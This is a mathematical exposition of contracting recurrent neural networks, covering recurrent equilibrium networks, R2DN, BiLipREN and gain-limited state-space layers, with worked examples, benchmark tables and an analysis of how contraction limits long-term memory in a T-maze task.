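In continuous time the cancellation is exact, because the rate of change of $d_1^2 + d_2^2$ contains the terms $+2c\,d_1d_2$ and $-2c\,d_1d_2$, which sum to zero for any $c$. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine build large networks on this principle in *RNNs of RNNs* (2022). Each part is a contracting network with its own metric, and the feedback between any two parts is opposite in sign once those metrics are taken into account. The whole network then contracts for any connection strength, so training can adjust that strength freely. In one version, the weights within each part stay fixed and gradient descent trains only the connections between parts.

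A computer runs such a network in discrete steps, where the cancellation is only partial, as the limit of 0.6 in the example shows. With a step of length $\Delta$, the simplest integration scheme multiplies the error of a pair that decays at rate 1 by $\sqrt{(1-\Delta)^2 + c^2\Delta^2}$. For $c = 10$, this factor is below 1 only if $\Delta$ is less than about 0.02. A strongly connected assembly therefore needs either short steps or a separate proof of contraction for the discrete version that the policy runs.

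## Recurrent equilibrium networks and their successors

Projection and penalties correct a network that ordinary training may push outside the guaranteed range. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) needs no such correction. Gradient descent adjusts a vector of free numbers, and a formula that Revay and colleagues call a direct parameterization converts any such vector into weights that satisfy a contraction condition. Unlike the conditions for LSTMs and GRUs, their condition does not require bounded observations.

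### Activations that depend on one another

With $n$ entries in the hidden state and $q$ activations, a REN computes

$$\begin{aligned}
h_{t+1} &= A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 o_t + b_h,\\
v_t &= C_1 h_t + D_{11} w_t + D_{12} o_t + b_v, \qquad w_t = \sigma(v_t),\\
y_t &= C_2 h_t + D_{21} w_t + D_{22} o_t + b_y.
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$, such as tanh or the ReLU function $\max(0, x)$, acts on each entry separately, and everything else is linear. The earlier tanh network $\tanh(Wh_t + Uo_t)$ is the special case with $B_1 = I$, $C_1 = W$, $D_{12} = U$ and both $A$ and $D_{11}$ equal to zero. The unusual term is $D_{11}w_t$, which feeds the outputs of the activations back into their own inputs within the same step. The network therefore has to solve

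$$w_t = \sigma(D_{11}w_t + b_t),$$

where $b_t$ collects the contributions of the hidden state, the observation and the bias.

If $D_{11} = 0$, there is no implicit equation to solve, and each step applies a single layer of neurons. If $D_{11}$ is strictly lower triangular, each neuron receives outputs only from earlier neurons, so the network can compute the neurons' outputs in order. Revay and colleagues call this version acyclic. It includes ordinary deep feedforward networks, with each layer's weights in a block just below the diagonal.

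A full $D_{11}$ allows loops, so the equation may have several solutions or none. For example, a single ReLU neuron with a loop satisfies $w = \max(0, dw + b)$. With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the only solution is $w = 2$. With $d = 2$ and $b = -1$, both $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ are solutions, and with $d = 2$ and $b = 1$ there is no solution.

The equation has exactly one solution for every $b_t$ if there is a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries such that

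$$\mathcal W = 2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda \succ 0.$$

For one neuron this means $d < 1$. The proof that there is at most one solution uses only the fact that the slope of the activation lies between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta w$ be the difference between two solutions and $\Delta v = D_{11}\Delta w$ the corresponding difference in inputs. Each entry $\Delta w_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$, so $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$. Multiplying by $2\Lambda_i$ and summing over the neurons gives $-\Delta w^\top \mathcal W\,\Delta w \ge 0$, so $\Delta w = 0$ if $\mathcal W$ is positive definite.

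An equation can have a solution that repeated substitution fails to find. For example, $w = \max(0, 1 - 3w)$ has the solution 0.25, but substitution starting from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Revay and colleagues instead use a more careful iterative method, Peaceman–Rachford splitting. Training also requires a second solve at each step to obtain the gradient.

### The contraction condition

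Run two copies of the network on the same observations and write $\Delta$ for the difference between them. The observations and biases cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta h_{t+1} = A\,\Delta h_t + B_1\Delta w_t, \qquad \Delta v_t = C_1\Delta h_t + D_{11}\Delta w_t.$$

The activations are the only nonlinear part, and the slope limits constrain them exactly as in the uniqueness proof:

$$\Gamma_t = 2\,\Delta w_t^\top\Lambda(\Delta v_t - \Delta w_t) \;\ge\; 0.$$

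Now measure the squared distance between the hidden states by $V_t = \Delta h_t^\top P\,\Delta h_t$ for some positive definite $P$. Revay and colleagues require $P$ and $\Lambda$ to satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix} P & -C_1^\top\Lambda\\ -\Lambda C_1 & \mathcal W\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}A^\top\\ B_1^\top\end{pmatrix}P\begin{pmatrix}A & B_1\end{pmatrix} \succ 0.$$

To see what this achieves, multiply the matrix from both sides by the stacked vector $(\Delta h_t, \Delta w_t)$. The first matrix gives $V_t - \Gamma_t$, because substituting the formula for $\Delta v_t$ into $\Gamma_t$ produces the terms with $C_1$ and $\mathcal W$ with their signs reversed. The second gives $V_{t+1}$. The total is positive for any nonzero difference, so

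$$V_{t+1} - V_t < -\Gamma_t \le 0.$$

The paper's appendix gives the middle term as $\Gamma_t$ without the minus sign, which contradicts its statement that $\Gamma_t$ is never negative. Because the matrix inequality is strict, there is a fixed $\alpha < 1$ such that $V_{t+1} \le \alpha V_t$ at every step. The distance is the square root of $V_t$, so the contraction rate is $\lambda = \sqrt\alpha$. The overshoot constant $K$ is at most the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $P$.

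The smallest example has one state and one neuron, $h_{t+1} = a h_t + b\tanh(c h_t + o_t)$, with no implicit term. Let $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.4$ and $c = 1$. With $P = 1$ and $\Lambda = 0.55$ the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 - 0.25 & -0.55 - 0.2\\ -0.55 - 0.2 & 1.1 - 0.16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75 & -0.75\\ -0.75 & 0.94\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is 0.1425 and its diagonal entries are positive, so it is positive definite and the network contracts. If $b = 0.6$, the determinant becomes $-\Lambda^2 + 0.9\Lambda - 0.36$, which is negative for every $\Lambda$. Scaling $P$ does not help because $\Lambda$ can scale with it.

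The second network fails the test because it really is not contracting. The slope of the update is $a + bc\,s$, where $s$ is the slope of tanh, so it ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 for $b = 0.4$ but reaches 1.1 for $b = 0.6$. When the observations are all 0, the second network has two stable states, at about +0.79 and −0.79. For one state and one neuron, the matrix inequality has a solution exactly when $|a| < 1$ and $|a + bc| < 1$, so the test is exact. For the first network, it certifies $\lambda = 0.92$ with $\Lambda = 0.55$ and the true rate of 0.9 with $\Lambda = 0.36$.

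A bound that only added absolute values would reject some of these networks. For $a = 0.5$, $b = -1.2$ and $c = 1$, it gives $0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7$, but the true slope lies between −0.7 and 0.5, and the matrix inequality holds with $P = 1$ and $\Lambda = 1.35$. The implicit term can also make a network contract. If $D_{11} = -1$, the neuron's output is subtracted from its own input, which halves its largest slope, so the network with $b = 0.6$ contracts after all.

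With more neurons, the condition is still sufficient for contraction but no longer necessary. It includes the diagonal test from the theory of tanh networks, since setting $\Lambda = P$ with $P$ diagonal in the tanh case reduces the inequality to $P - W^\top P W \succ 0$. According to Revay and colleagues, RENs also include all stable linear systems and all earlier sets of contracting recurrent networks, among them Miller and Hardt's.

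A proof that signals stay bounded can use a stronger set of constraints than a proof of contraction, because two neurons with the same activation and the same input have the same output. A proof of contraction deals with changes in input and output, and two neurons with the same change in input can have different changes in output. For example, if one tanh neuron's input goes from 0 to 1 and another's goes from 10 to 11, the first output changes by 0.76 and the second by almost nothing. The proof of contraction must therefore treat each neuron separately.

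### Weights from free numbers

The matrix inequality multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown $P$ and $\Lambda$, so it is awkward to impose during training. A change of variables removes the products. Choose an invertible matrix $E$ and work with

$$F = EA, \quad \mathcal B_1 = EB_1, \quad \mathcal C_1 = \Lambda C_1, \quad \mathcal D_{11} = \Lambda D_{11}.$$

Let $H$ be the symmetric matrix with three rows and three columns of blocks, given by

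$$\begin{aligned}
H_{11} &= E + E^\top - \mathcal P, & H_{22} &= \mathcal W, & H_{33} &= \mathcal P,\\
H_{21} &= -\mathcal C_1, & H_{31} &= F, & H_{32} &= \mathcal B_1,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathcal W$ now reads $2\Lambda - \mathcal D_{11} - \mathcal D_{11}^\top$. If $H$ is positive definite, the network contracts, with $P = E^\top\mathcal P^{-1}E$. Every block is linear in the new unknowns, and the change loses nothing, since any solution of the old inequality gives one of the new inequality with $E = \mathcal P = P$.

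Revay and colleagues then reverse the problem. Instead of choosing weights and checking that $H$ is positive definite, they choose a positive definite $H$ and read off the weights. For the acyclic version the steps are:

1. Take any square matrix $X$ with $2n+q$ rows and compute $H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. This matrix is always positive definite.
2. Divide $H$ into blocks of sizes $n$, $q$ and $n$, and set $F = H_{31}$, $\mathcal B_1 = H_{32}$, $\mathcal P = H_{33}$ and $\mathcal C_1 = -H_{21}$.
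3. Set $E = \frac12(H_{11} + \mathcal P + Y - Y^\top)$ with any square matrix $Y$. Adding the transpose cancels $Y$, so $E + E^\top - \mathcal P$ equals $H_{11}$ as required.
4. Set $\Lambda$ to half the diagonal of $H_{22}$, and $\mathcal D_{11}$ to minus the part of $H_{22}$ below the diagonal.
5. Recover $A = E^{-1}F$, $B_1 = E^{-1}\mathcal B_1$, $C_1 = \Lambda^{-1}\mathcal C_1$ and $D_{11} = \Lambda^{-1}\mathcal D_{11}$.

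The biases and the matrices that involve observations or outputs don't affect contraction, so they can take any values. For a full $D_{11}$, step 4 uses two more sets of free parameters, one for $\Lambda$ and one for the part of $D_{11}$ that $H_{22}$ does not determine.

For one state and one neuron, let $X$ have rows $(1,0,1)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$. If we ignore $\epsilon$, $H$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. The steps give $F = \mathcal B_1 = 1$, $\mathcal P = 2$, $\mathcal C_1 = -1$, $E = 2$ and $\Lambda = 1$, so $A = B_1 = 0.5$ and $C_1 = -1$. The network's slope lies between 0 and 0.5, so the network contracts.

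Without the neuron, no choice of $X$ can fail. The recovered weight is $A = 2H_{31}/(H_{11} + H_{33})$, and because $H$ is positive definite, $|H_{31}| < \sqrt{H_{11}H_{33}} \le (H_{11} + H_{33})/2$. So $|A|$ is always below 1.

A designer can also fix the rate in advance by replacing $\mathcal P$ with $\mathcal P/\alpha$ in the first block and in step 3. The factor $\alpha$ applies to the squared distance, so guaranteeing $\lambda = 0.9$ requires $\alpha = 0.81$.

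Every $X$ gives a contracting network, so sampling $X$ at random produces a random one. Revay and colleagues use this to generate echo state networks that are guaranteed to forget, and fit the output layers by least squares.

The drawback is the larger number of parameters. With 75 states and 150 neurons, $X$ alone has 90,000 entries, while $A$, $B_1$, $C_1$ and $D_{11}$ together have at most 50,625.

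### Prescribing the gain

Every contracting REN has a finite incremental gain, but that gain may be large. To limit it to a chosen $\gamma$, the proof needs a stronger inequality for two copies that receive different observations:

$$V_{t+1} - V_t \;\le\; \gamma\,\|\Delta o_t\|^2 - \frac1\gamma\,\|\Delta y_t\|^2.$$

Adding this up over time from a shared starting state gives $\sum\|\Delta y_t\|^2 \le \gamma^2\sum\|\Delta o_t\|^2$, which is the definition of an incremental gain of at most $\gamma$. If $D_{22} = 0$, so that the observation has no direct linear path to the output, the construction changes only in the first step:

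$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I + \frac1\gamma\left(M_oM_o^\top + M_yM_y^\top\right), \qquad M_o = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ -\mathcal D_{12}\\ \mathcal B_2\end{pmatrix}, \quad M_y = \begin{pmatrix}C_2^\top\\ D_{21}^\top\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\mathcal B_2 = EB_2$ and $\mathcal D_{12} = \Lambda D_{12}$ are free numbers, as are $C_2$ and $D_{21}$. Large input and output weights or a small $\gamma$ enlarge $H$ and therefore $E$. Step 5 divides by $E$, so the recovered weights shrink.

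A linear network with one state and no neurons illustrates the effect of a gain limit. Let $X^\top X$ have 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and let $C_2 = \mathcal B_2 = 2$. Without a gain limit, $E = 2$, which gives $A = 0.5$, $B_2 = 1$ and a gain of $2/(1-0.5) = 4$. With $\gamma = 1$, both diagonal entries of $H$ rise from 2 to 6, so $E = 6$, which gives $A = 1/6$, $B_2 = 1/3$ and a gain of 0.8. The state also forgets faster because its contraction rate $A$ is smaller.

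When the observation does have a direct path to the output, Revay and colleagues first construct $D_{22} = \gamma Z$, where $Z$ is a matrix of norm below 1 that is also obtained from free numbers. They then adjust the terms in $H$. The same method imposes other conditions on pairs of runs, such as incremental passivity, which is used in robotics to help keep a robot stable when it touches its surroundings.

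### Vibrations of a fighter jet

Revay and colleagues tested how much these limits reduce accuracy on a ground vibration benchmark. A shaker on a wing of an F-16 vibrates the aircraft, and the model predicts the readings of three accelerometers. The data contain seven experiments of 73,728 samples each, four for training and three for testing. Each model had about 118,000 parameters, which meant 340 neurons for a standard recurrent network, 170 for an LSTM, and 75 states with 150 activations for the RENs.

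They measured the error relative to the size of the true signal. To measure sensitivity, they used gradient ascent to search for pairs of input sequences that maximize the ratio of output change to input change. The largest ratio they found is a lower bound on the true gain, while the prescribed $\gamma$ is an upper bound.

| Certified gain | Observed gain, acyclic | Error, acyclic | Observed gain, full $D_{11}$ | Error, full $D_{11}$ |
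|---|---|---|---|---|
| none prescribed | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.3 | 16.8% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |

For the acyclic networks, a certified gain of 60 halves the observed sensitivity and raises the error by 2.3 percentage points. Tightening the limit to 10 cuts the sensitivity by another factor of five but makes the error almost twice that of the unrestricted network. The certificate is tight at 10, where the true gain must lie between 8.8 and 10. At 100, the gap between 60.6 and 100 may come from a loose proof, an incomplete search or a network that does not use its whole allowance.

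The standard networks had no such limit. Revay and colleagues report that the RENs typically had about 10% of the sensitivity of the standard recurrent network. They also plotted how four models responded to an adversarial change of total size below 0.05. The gains were 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. They do not identify which model had which gain, but they describe the standard recurrent network and the LSTM as very sensitive, so the two largest gains presumably belong to them. A gain of 980 means an input change of size 0.05 can change the output by 49, compared with 0.43 for a gain of 8.6.

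The RENs with a loose gain limit had a slightly lower test error than the LSTM, so robustness did not require a less accurate model. Revay and colleagues attribute part of the RENs' accuracy to the implicit term. Their earlier contracting network, which lacks this term, had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the acyclic REN. The table shows no further benefit from the loops of a full $D_{11}$.

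The second benchmark was the Wiener–Hammerstein system, an electronic circuit. The models had about 42,000 parameters and were trained on noisy data, and the RENs were typically about 1% as sensitive as the standard recurrent network. Both benchmarks measure the gain from input to output, not recovery after a fault. A gain-limited REN is also contracting, but bounding its recovery time requires $K$ and $\lambda$, which must be computed from $P$.

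### Estimating an unseen state

Another experiment is closer to the task of a policy with incomplete sensors. Revay and colleagues train a contracting REN $\hat x_{t+1} = f_o(\hat x_t, u_t, y_t)$ as an observer, a system that estimates the full state of a physical process from a few measurements. Here $u_t$ is the known input to the process and $y_t$ is the measurement. If the network always predicts the true next state when given the true state, then the true trajectory is one of its possible runs. Since all its runs converge to one another, its estimate then converges to the true state from any starting guess.

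In practice the one-step prediction is imperfect. If its error is at most $\rho$, the estimate's error eventually stays within $\frac{2\rho}{1-\alpha}$ times the overshoot constant of the metric. This is the same kind of bound as for a sustained perturbation, with the prediction error in place of the corruption.

They tested the method on a simulated reaction–diffusion process, of the type that describes combustion, on a line divided into 51 points. The network received the boundary value and one measurement from the centre. The true state started at 1 everywhere and the estimate at 0, and the error quickly decayed to near zero. A second simulation of the process, started from 0 with the same boundary values, did not converge to the first. The process therefore does not forget its starting state on its own, so the measurement must have corrected the estimate.

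### Removing the implicit layer

RENs are slow to run. An acyclic REN has to compute its neurons one after another, which suits ordinary processors but makes poor use of the parallel hardware of a graphics processor (GPU). *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) avoids this sequential computation by setting $D_{11} = 0$ and replacing the simple activations with a feedforward network $\phi$, so that $w_t = \phi(v_t)$. $\phi$ must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and several direct parameterizations of such networks exist.

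The proof of contraction becomes shorter. The linear part is built so that, for two copies with the same observations,

$$V_{t+1} - V_t < \|\Delta w_t\|^2 - \|\Delta v_t\|^2.$$

Since $\phi$ never increases the distance between two inputs, $\|\Delta w_t\| \le \|\Delta v_t\|$, so the right side is never positive. This is a small-gain argument. The linear part maps $w$ to $v$ with a gain below 1 and $\phi$ maps $v$ to $w$ with a gain of at most 1, so an error shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

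The argument ignores the sign of the activation's slope, so it seems stricter than the REN condition. For example, the earlier network $0.5h - 1.2\tanh(h)$ satisfies the REN inequality but fails the small-gain test, because its linear part has a gain of $1.2/(1 - 0.5) = 2.4$ from $w$ to $v$. But the same update can be written as $-0.1h + 0.6\,\phi(h)$ with $\phi(h) = h - 2\tanh(h)$. The slope of this $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1, and the new linear part has a gain of $0.6/0.9 = 0.67$, so the network now passes. Barbara and colleagues point out more generally that training learns the linear and nonlinear parts together, so it can find a split that passes the test.

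The construction of the weights follows the REN recipe with one fewer block. $C_1$ and $\mathcal B_1$ are free, the matrix is

$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I + \begin{pmatrix} C_1^\top C_1 & 0\\ 0 & \mathcal B_1\mathcal B_1^\top\end{pmatrix},$$

and $E$, $A$ and $B_1$ come from it as before. There is also a version with a prescribed gain, but it requires $D_{22} = 0$, which Barbara and colleagues say may limit the model when the gain limit is tight.

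They compared the two architectures on a modern GPU, using acyclic RENs and similar numbers of parameters.

| Task | REN inference time | R2DN inference time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration, per step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× |
| Reaction–diffusion observer, per step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× |
| Handwritten digits, 784 pixels in sequence | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 1,024 pixels in sequence | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× |

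On a feedback control task, the speedup was 45.7×. The R2DN was slightly less accurate than the REN on the F-16 data and the photographs, but better as an observer. When Barbara and colleagues enlarged both models to fit a test function more closely, the time to compute gradients rose about 5.5 times as steeply for the REN as for the R2DN.

An R2DN also allows more choice of $\phi$. It can be a convolutional network, which would suit a policy that receives camera images. It is unclear how to give a REN's implicit layer that structure while keeping its guarantees. For the same number of parameters, an R2DN whose $\phi$ has $L$ layers has about $\sqrt L$ times as many neurons as a REN. All of these experiments used contracting networks with no prescribed gain limit. The accuracy of gain-limited R2DNs is untested, so the trade-off in the F-16 table may look different for them.

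### Outputs that preserve differences

An upper limit on the gain prevents a network from overreacting, but a network that ignores its observations altogether also satisfies it. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, add a lower limit. Their network is $(\mu,\nu)$-bi-Lipschitz, which means that for two observation sequences from the same starting state

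$$\mu\,\|\Delta o\| \;\le\; \|\Delta y\| \;\le\; \nu\,\|\Delta o\|,$$

where the norms cover the whole sequence. Different observations must then lead to measurably different outputs, and a second recurrent network can reconstruct the observations from the outputs. In the BiLipREN, this inverse network is also a contracting REN.

Contraction of the original network does not guarantee that the observations can be reconstructed from its outputs. Consider $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + o_t$ with output $y_t = h_t + o_t$. Substituting $o_t = y_t - h_t$ gives the inverse network $h_{t+1} = -0.5h_t + y_t$, which contracts. If the output is $2h_t + o_t$ instead, the inverse is $h_{t+1} = -1.5h_t + y_t$. An error in its initial state then grows by half at every step, so the reconstruction fails even though the original network's hidden state evolves as before. The first network forgets at a rate of 0.5 without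 losing information, because the information that leaves the hidden state has already appeared in the outputs.

Zhang, Wang and Manchester obtain both limits from one condition on the sum over time of the products of input and output differences, written $\langle\Delta y, \Delta o\rangle$:

$$(\mu+\nu)\,\langle\Delta y,\Delta o\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\nu\,\|\Delta o\|^2 + \|\Delta y\|^2.$$

The product on the left is at most $\|\Delta y\|\,\|\Delta o\|$, so the condition implies $(\|\Delta y\| - \mu\|\Delta o\|)(\nu\|\Delta o\| - \|\Delta y\|) \ge 0$, and $\|\Delta y\|$ must lie between $\mu\|\Delta o\|$ and $\nu\|\Delta o\|$. The REN construction can impose this condition, so a direct parameterization follows. The matrix inequality in their paper appears to have its two coefficients swapped. A static output $y = Do$ satisfies the printed version when $D$ lies between $1/\nu$ and $1/\mu$ instead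 of between $\mu$ and $\nu$.

They tested a model with limits $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 5$ on a simulated chain of four carts joined by nonlinear springs. A force pushes the first cart, and the model predicts the position of the last. Its fitting error was somewhat higher than that of a contracting REN with the same numbers of states and neurons. But it could reconstruct the force from noisy positions and with the wrong initial state, which the contracting REN has no guarantee of doing. The theoretical bound on the reconstruction is weak, because it allows a perturbation of the input to grow by a factor of $\nu/\mu$, which is 50 here.

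The paper also gives a contraction rate of 0.9 and an overshoot of about 3.03, which together bound the recovery time. An error of 0.1 in the hidden state is guaranteed to fall to 0.01 within 33 steps, 11 more than without the overshoot.

### State-space models with a prescribed gain

Both RENs and R2DNs have to process a sequence one step at a time. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, give this as one of two reasons why RENs are computationally demanding, along with the implicit equation. Stacks of linear recurrences avoid this step-by-step processing. With a diagonal matrix, a method called parallel scan combines the steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the number of successive operations grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

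The linear recurrent unit already guarantees that each layer contracts, but it does not limit the gain. A layer that multiplies its state by 0.99 and adds its input has a gain of 100. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, give direct parameterizations of the linear layers that keep the gain of each below a chosen value. A nonlinear function with Lipschitz constant $\zeta_i$ follows each layer, and a skip connection adds the layer's input to the result. If the linear part has gain $\gamma_i$, the whole layer therefore has a gain of at most $\gamma_i\zeta_i + 1$. These factors multiply through the stack, so the last matrix has to be scaled by

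$$\frac{\gamma}{\|\tilde E\|\,\|\tilde H\|}\prod_i\frac{1}{\gamma_i\zeta_i + 1},$$

where $\tilde E$ and $\tilde H$ are the unscaled matrices at the entrance and exit of the stack. Three layers with $\gamma_i\zeta_i = 1$ reduce the output eightfold. The gains $\gamma_i$ are free to change during training, since the last matrix compensates for them.

The gain in this work compares the size of the output with the size of the input, $\|y\| \le \gamma\|o\|$, but measuring the effect of a corrupted sensor requires comparing the differences between two runs. The two versions of gain coincide for a linear layer, and the argument for the stack also works for differences if the nonlinear functions are Lipschitz. However, the experiments used gated linear units between the layers. A gated unit $x\,\sigma(z)$ is never larger than $x$, so it can satisfy a limit on size, but as in the earlier stack with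 a gate, a small change in $z$ has a large effect when $x$ is large. With ordinary gated units, the certified number therefore does not bound the effect of a perturbation unless the signals inside the network are also bounded.

Massai and colleagues offer two versions of the linear layer. The dense version can represent almost every linear system that has equal numbers of inputs, states and outputs and a gain within the limit, but its matrix is not diagonal, so it has to run step by step. The diagonal version can use a parallel scan but cannot represent some of these systems. In one test, both had to imitate a linear system with a gain of 3. The dense version reached that gain once its limit was somewhat above 3, while the diagonal version stayed well below it even with a limit of 12.

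The difference persisted in complete models with about 1,400 parameters each, on a benchmark that involves predicting the water level in a pair of tanks. The dense version had a test error of 0.316 (standard deviation 0.054) and trained in 83 seconds, while the diagonal version had a test error of 0.430 (standard deviation 0.140) and trained in 13 seconds. The gain limit was trainable in this test, so these results don't measure how a tight limit would affect performance.

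A layer with a limited gain can still retain inputs for a long time. Massai and colleagues start training with eigenvalues close to 1 in absolute value to give the state a long memory. This lowered the error when the target system also had a long memory. In one of their tests, the target had eigenvalues of absolute value 0.995, so an error takes about 138 steps to halve. A single real state with that rate and a gain limit of 3 satisfies $|c\,b| \le 3(1 - 0.995) = 0.015$, where $b$ and $c$ are its input and output weights. A pulse of size 1 then changes the output by at most 0.015 through this state, although the change lasts for hundreds of steps. As with the running average, the same limit applies to a cue that appears only once.

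Zakwan and colleagues use these models as controllers, where a known gain can help prove that the controller and machine are stable together.

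## What a contracting network cannot remember

Contraction shrinks every difference between two hidden states, whether it came from a faulty sensor or from a useful observation. This limits any policy that has to act on something it observed long ago. In the T-maze, where a cue at the start of a corridor determines the correct turn at the end, contraction bounds the success rate.

### Two histories that converge

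Two runs of the same policy start from the same hidden state but receive different cues, which leave their hidden states a distance $d$ apart. If both runs then receive the same $T$ observations, contraction brings the states to within $K\lambda^T d$ of each other at the junction.

Let $\pi(\text{left}\mid h)$ be the probability that the policy turns left from hidden state $h$. The total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, written TV, is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of actions. Suppose that TV is at most $L_\pi$ times the distance between the hidden states. If the two cues are equally likely and lead to the states $h^L$ and $h^R$, the probability of a correct turn is

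$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac12\,\pi(\text{left}\mid h^L) + \tfrac12\,\pi(\text{right}\mid h^R)
&\le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(\pi(\text{left}\mid h^L) - \pi(\text{left}\mid h^R)\big)\\
&\le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,L_\pi K\lambda^T d.
\end{aligned}$$

The first step holds because the probabilities of turning left and right from $h^R$ add up to at most 1. As the corridor gets longer, the bound falls toward one half, which a policy can get by guessing.

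For example, a network with the hidden state update $h_{t+1} = 0.95h_t + o_t$ might receive a cue of +1 for left or −1 for right, followed by readings of 0. Its policy turns left with probability $\sigma(g\,h)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $g$ is the gain of the readout, the function that turns the hidden state into an action.

| Delay $T$ | Cue left in the hidden state | Success rate with $g=1$ | Gain $g$ needed for 95% success |
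|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 64.5% | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 51.9% | 38 |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 50.1% | 497 |
| 200 | 0.000035 | 50.0% | 84,000 |

The argument assumes that $\lambda$ and $K$ stay fixed as the delay grows, that the later observations are the same in both runs, and that the readout has limited sensitivity. A designer can try to relax any of these assumptions.

### Matching the rate to the delay

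If the delay is known in advance, slower contraction preserves the cue. To keep half of it for $T$ steps, a network with $K=1$ needs $1-\lambda \approx 0.69/T$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.993 for a delay of 100. But the bound on the error from a sustained perturbation, $L\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, is then about $1.4\,T L\varepsilon$, which grows in proportion to the delay if $L$ stays the same. Although some contracting network can hold the cue for any given delay, no single one with a readout of limited sensitivity can do so for all delays.

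Giving up the fixed rate helps only a little if two runs must still converge, because the network eventually forgets the cue anyway. In the earlier network $h_{t+1} = h_t/(1+|h_t|) + o_t$, which converges without contracting, a difference of 1 between runs can still be 0.001 after 1,000 steps, compared with about $5\times10^{-23}$ at $\lambda = 0.95$.

### Storing the cue outside the hidden state

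The two runs can receive different observations if the agent can leave a trace of the cue in its environment. It could walk along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, then use its position to decide which way to turn.

A policy that receives its own previous action as an input can do something similar. Consider

$$h_{t+1} = o_t + a_{t-1}, \qquad a_t = \mathrm{sign}(h_{t+1}),$$

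where $a_{t-1}$ is 0 at the first step. The network contracts with $\lambda = 0$, since the new hidden state does not depend on the old one at all. Yet a cue of +1 produces the action +1, which produces +1 again at the next step, and so on for as long as the readings are 0. This works only if the corridor allows two different actions that both move the agent forward. A single false reading of −1.5 changes the action to −1, and the action stays at −1 after the sensor recovers. The memory is in the loop between the network and its actions, which the contraction of the network does not cover.

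### Amplifying a faded cue

In exact arithmetic, contraction does not have to erase the cue completely. After 100 steps at $\lambda=0.95$, the hidden state is 0.0059 for one cue and −0.0059 for the other. A readout with a gain of 169 restores these values to 1 and −1. A policy that always picks the action with the higher score needs no explicit gain, because the sign of the hidden state is enough. This policy has no finite $L_\pi$, so the bound on its success rate does not apply.

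But the readout amplifies everything else in the hidden state by the same factor. With a gain of 169, an error of 0.01 in the most recent reading becomes 1.7, which is larger than the restored cue. A sustained perturbation of 0.0003 is enough to reverse the turn. Amplifying the observations before they enter the network has the same drawback, because it enlarges both the cue and the errors.

Faster forgetting therefore makes this task harder to do robustly. With a cue of size 1 followed by $T$ further readings, the sign of the hidden state is safe as long as

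$$\varepsilon < \frac{\lambda^T}{1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^T}.$$

The right side increases with $\lambda$. At a delay of 100 it is 0.0003 for $\lambda = 0.95$, 0.0057 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and 0.0099 for the summing network, which has $\lambda = 1$ and is not contracting. In the earlier corridor example with five readings, the summing network withstood perturbations below 0.2, while the halving network would withstand only those below 0.032.

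A filter on the input can protect the cue if cues are larger than the errors. Suppose the network replaces each reading by 0 if its size is at most 0.5, and otherwise moves it 0.5 towards zero and doubles the result. A cue of 1 passes unchanged, and errors below 0.5 in the corridor never reach the hidden state. The network with $\lambda=0.95$ then turns correctly under any sustained perturbation below 0.5, but it is still fragile to anything that gets through the filter. A false reading of −0.503 just before the junction becomes −0.006 after filtering and reverses the turn, whereas a summing network with the same filter would need a false reading of −1.

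Computer arithmetic also limits how far a cue can fade before it is lost. If the same entry of the hidden state also holds a value of about 1, single-precision arithmetic rounds away any difference smaller than about $6\times10^{-8}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a cue of size 1 reaches that level after about 325 steps, and no readout can then recover it.

### Shift registers

A shift register stores the last $N$ readings in $N$ entries and moves each one along by one place at every step:

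$$h_{t+1} = (o_t,\; h_t^1,\; h_t^2,\; \dots,\; h_t^{N-1}).$$

The register holds each reading unchanged for $N$ steps and then drops it. Two copies that receive the same observations therefore agree exactly after $N$ steps, so the register contracts. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the smallest valid overshoot constant is $K = \lambda^{-(N-1)}$, because an error in the newest entry keeps its full size for $N-1$ steps. The proof uses a metric that weights each entry $\lambda$ times as heavily as the next newer one.

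A register with 101 entries can therefore recall a cue perfectly after a delay of 100 and still satisfy the definition with $\lambda = 0.95$. Its overshoot constant is 169, so $K\lambda^{100} = 1$ and the bound does not restrict the success rate. The register violates the assumption that $K$ is fixed, because doubling the delay requires 201 entries and raises $K$ to about 28,500.

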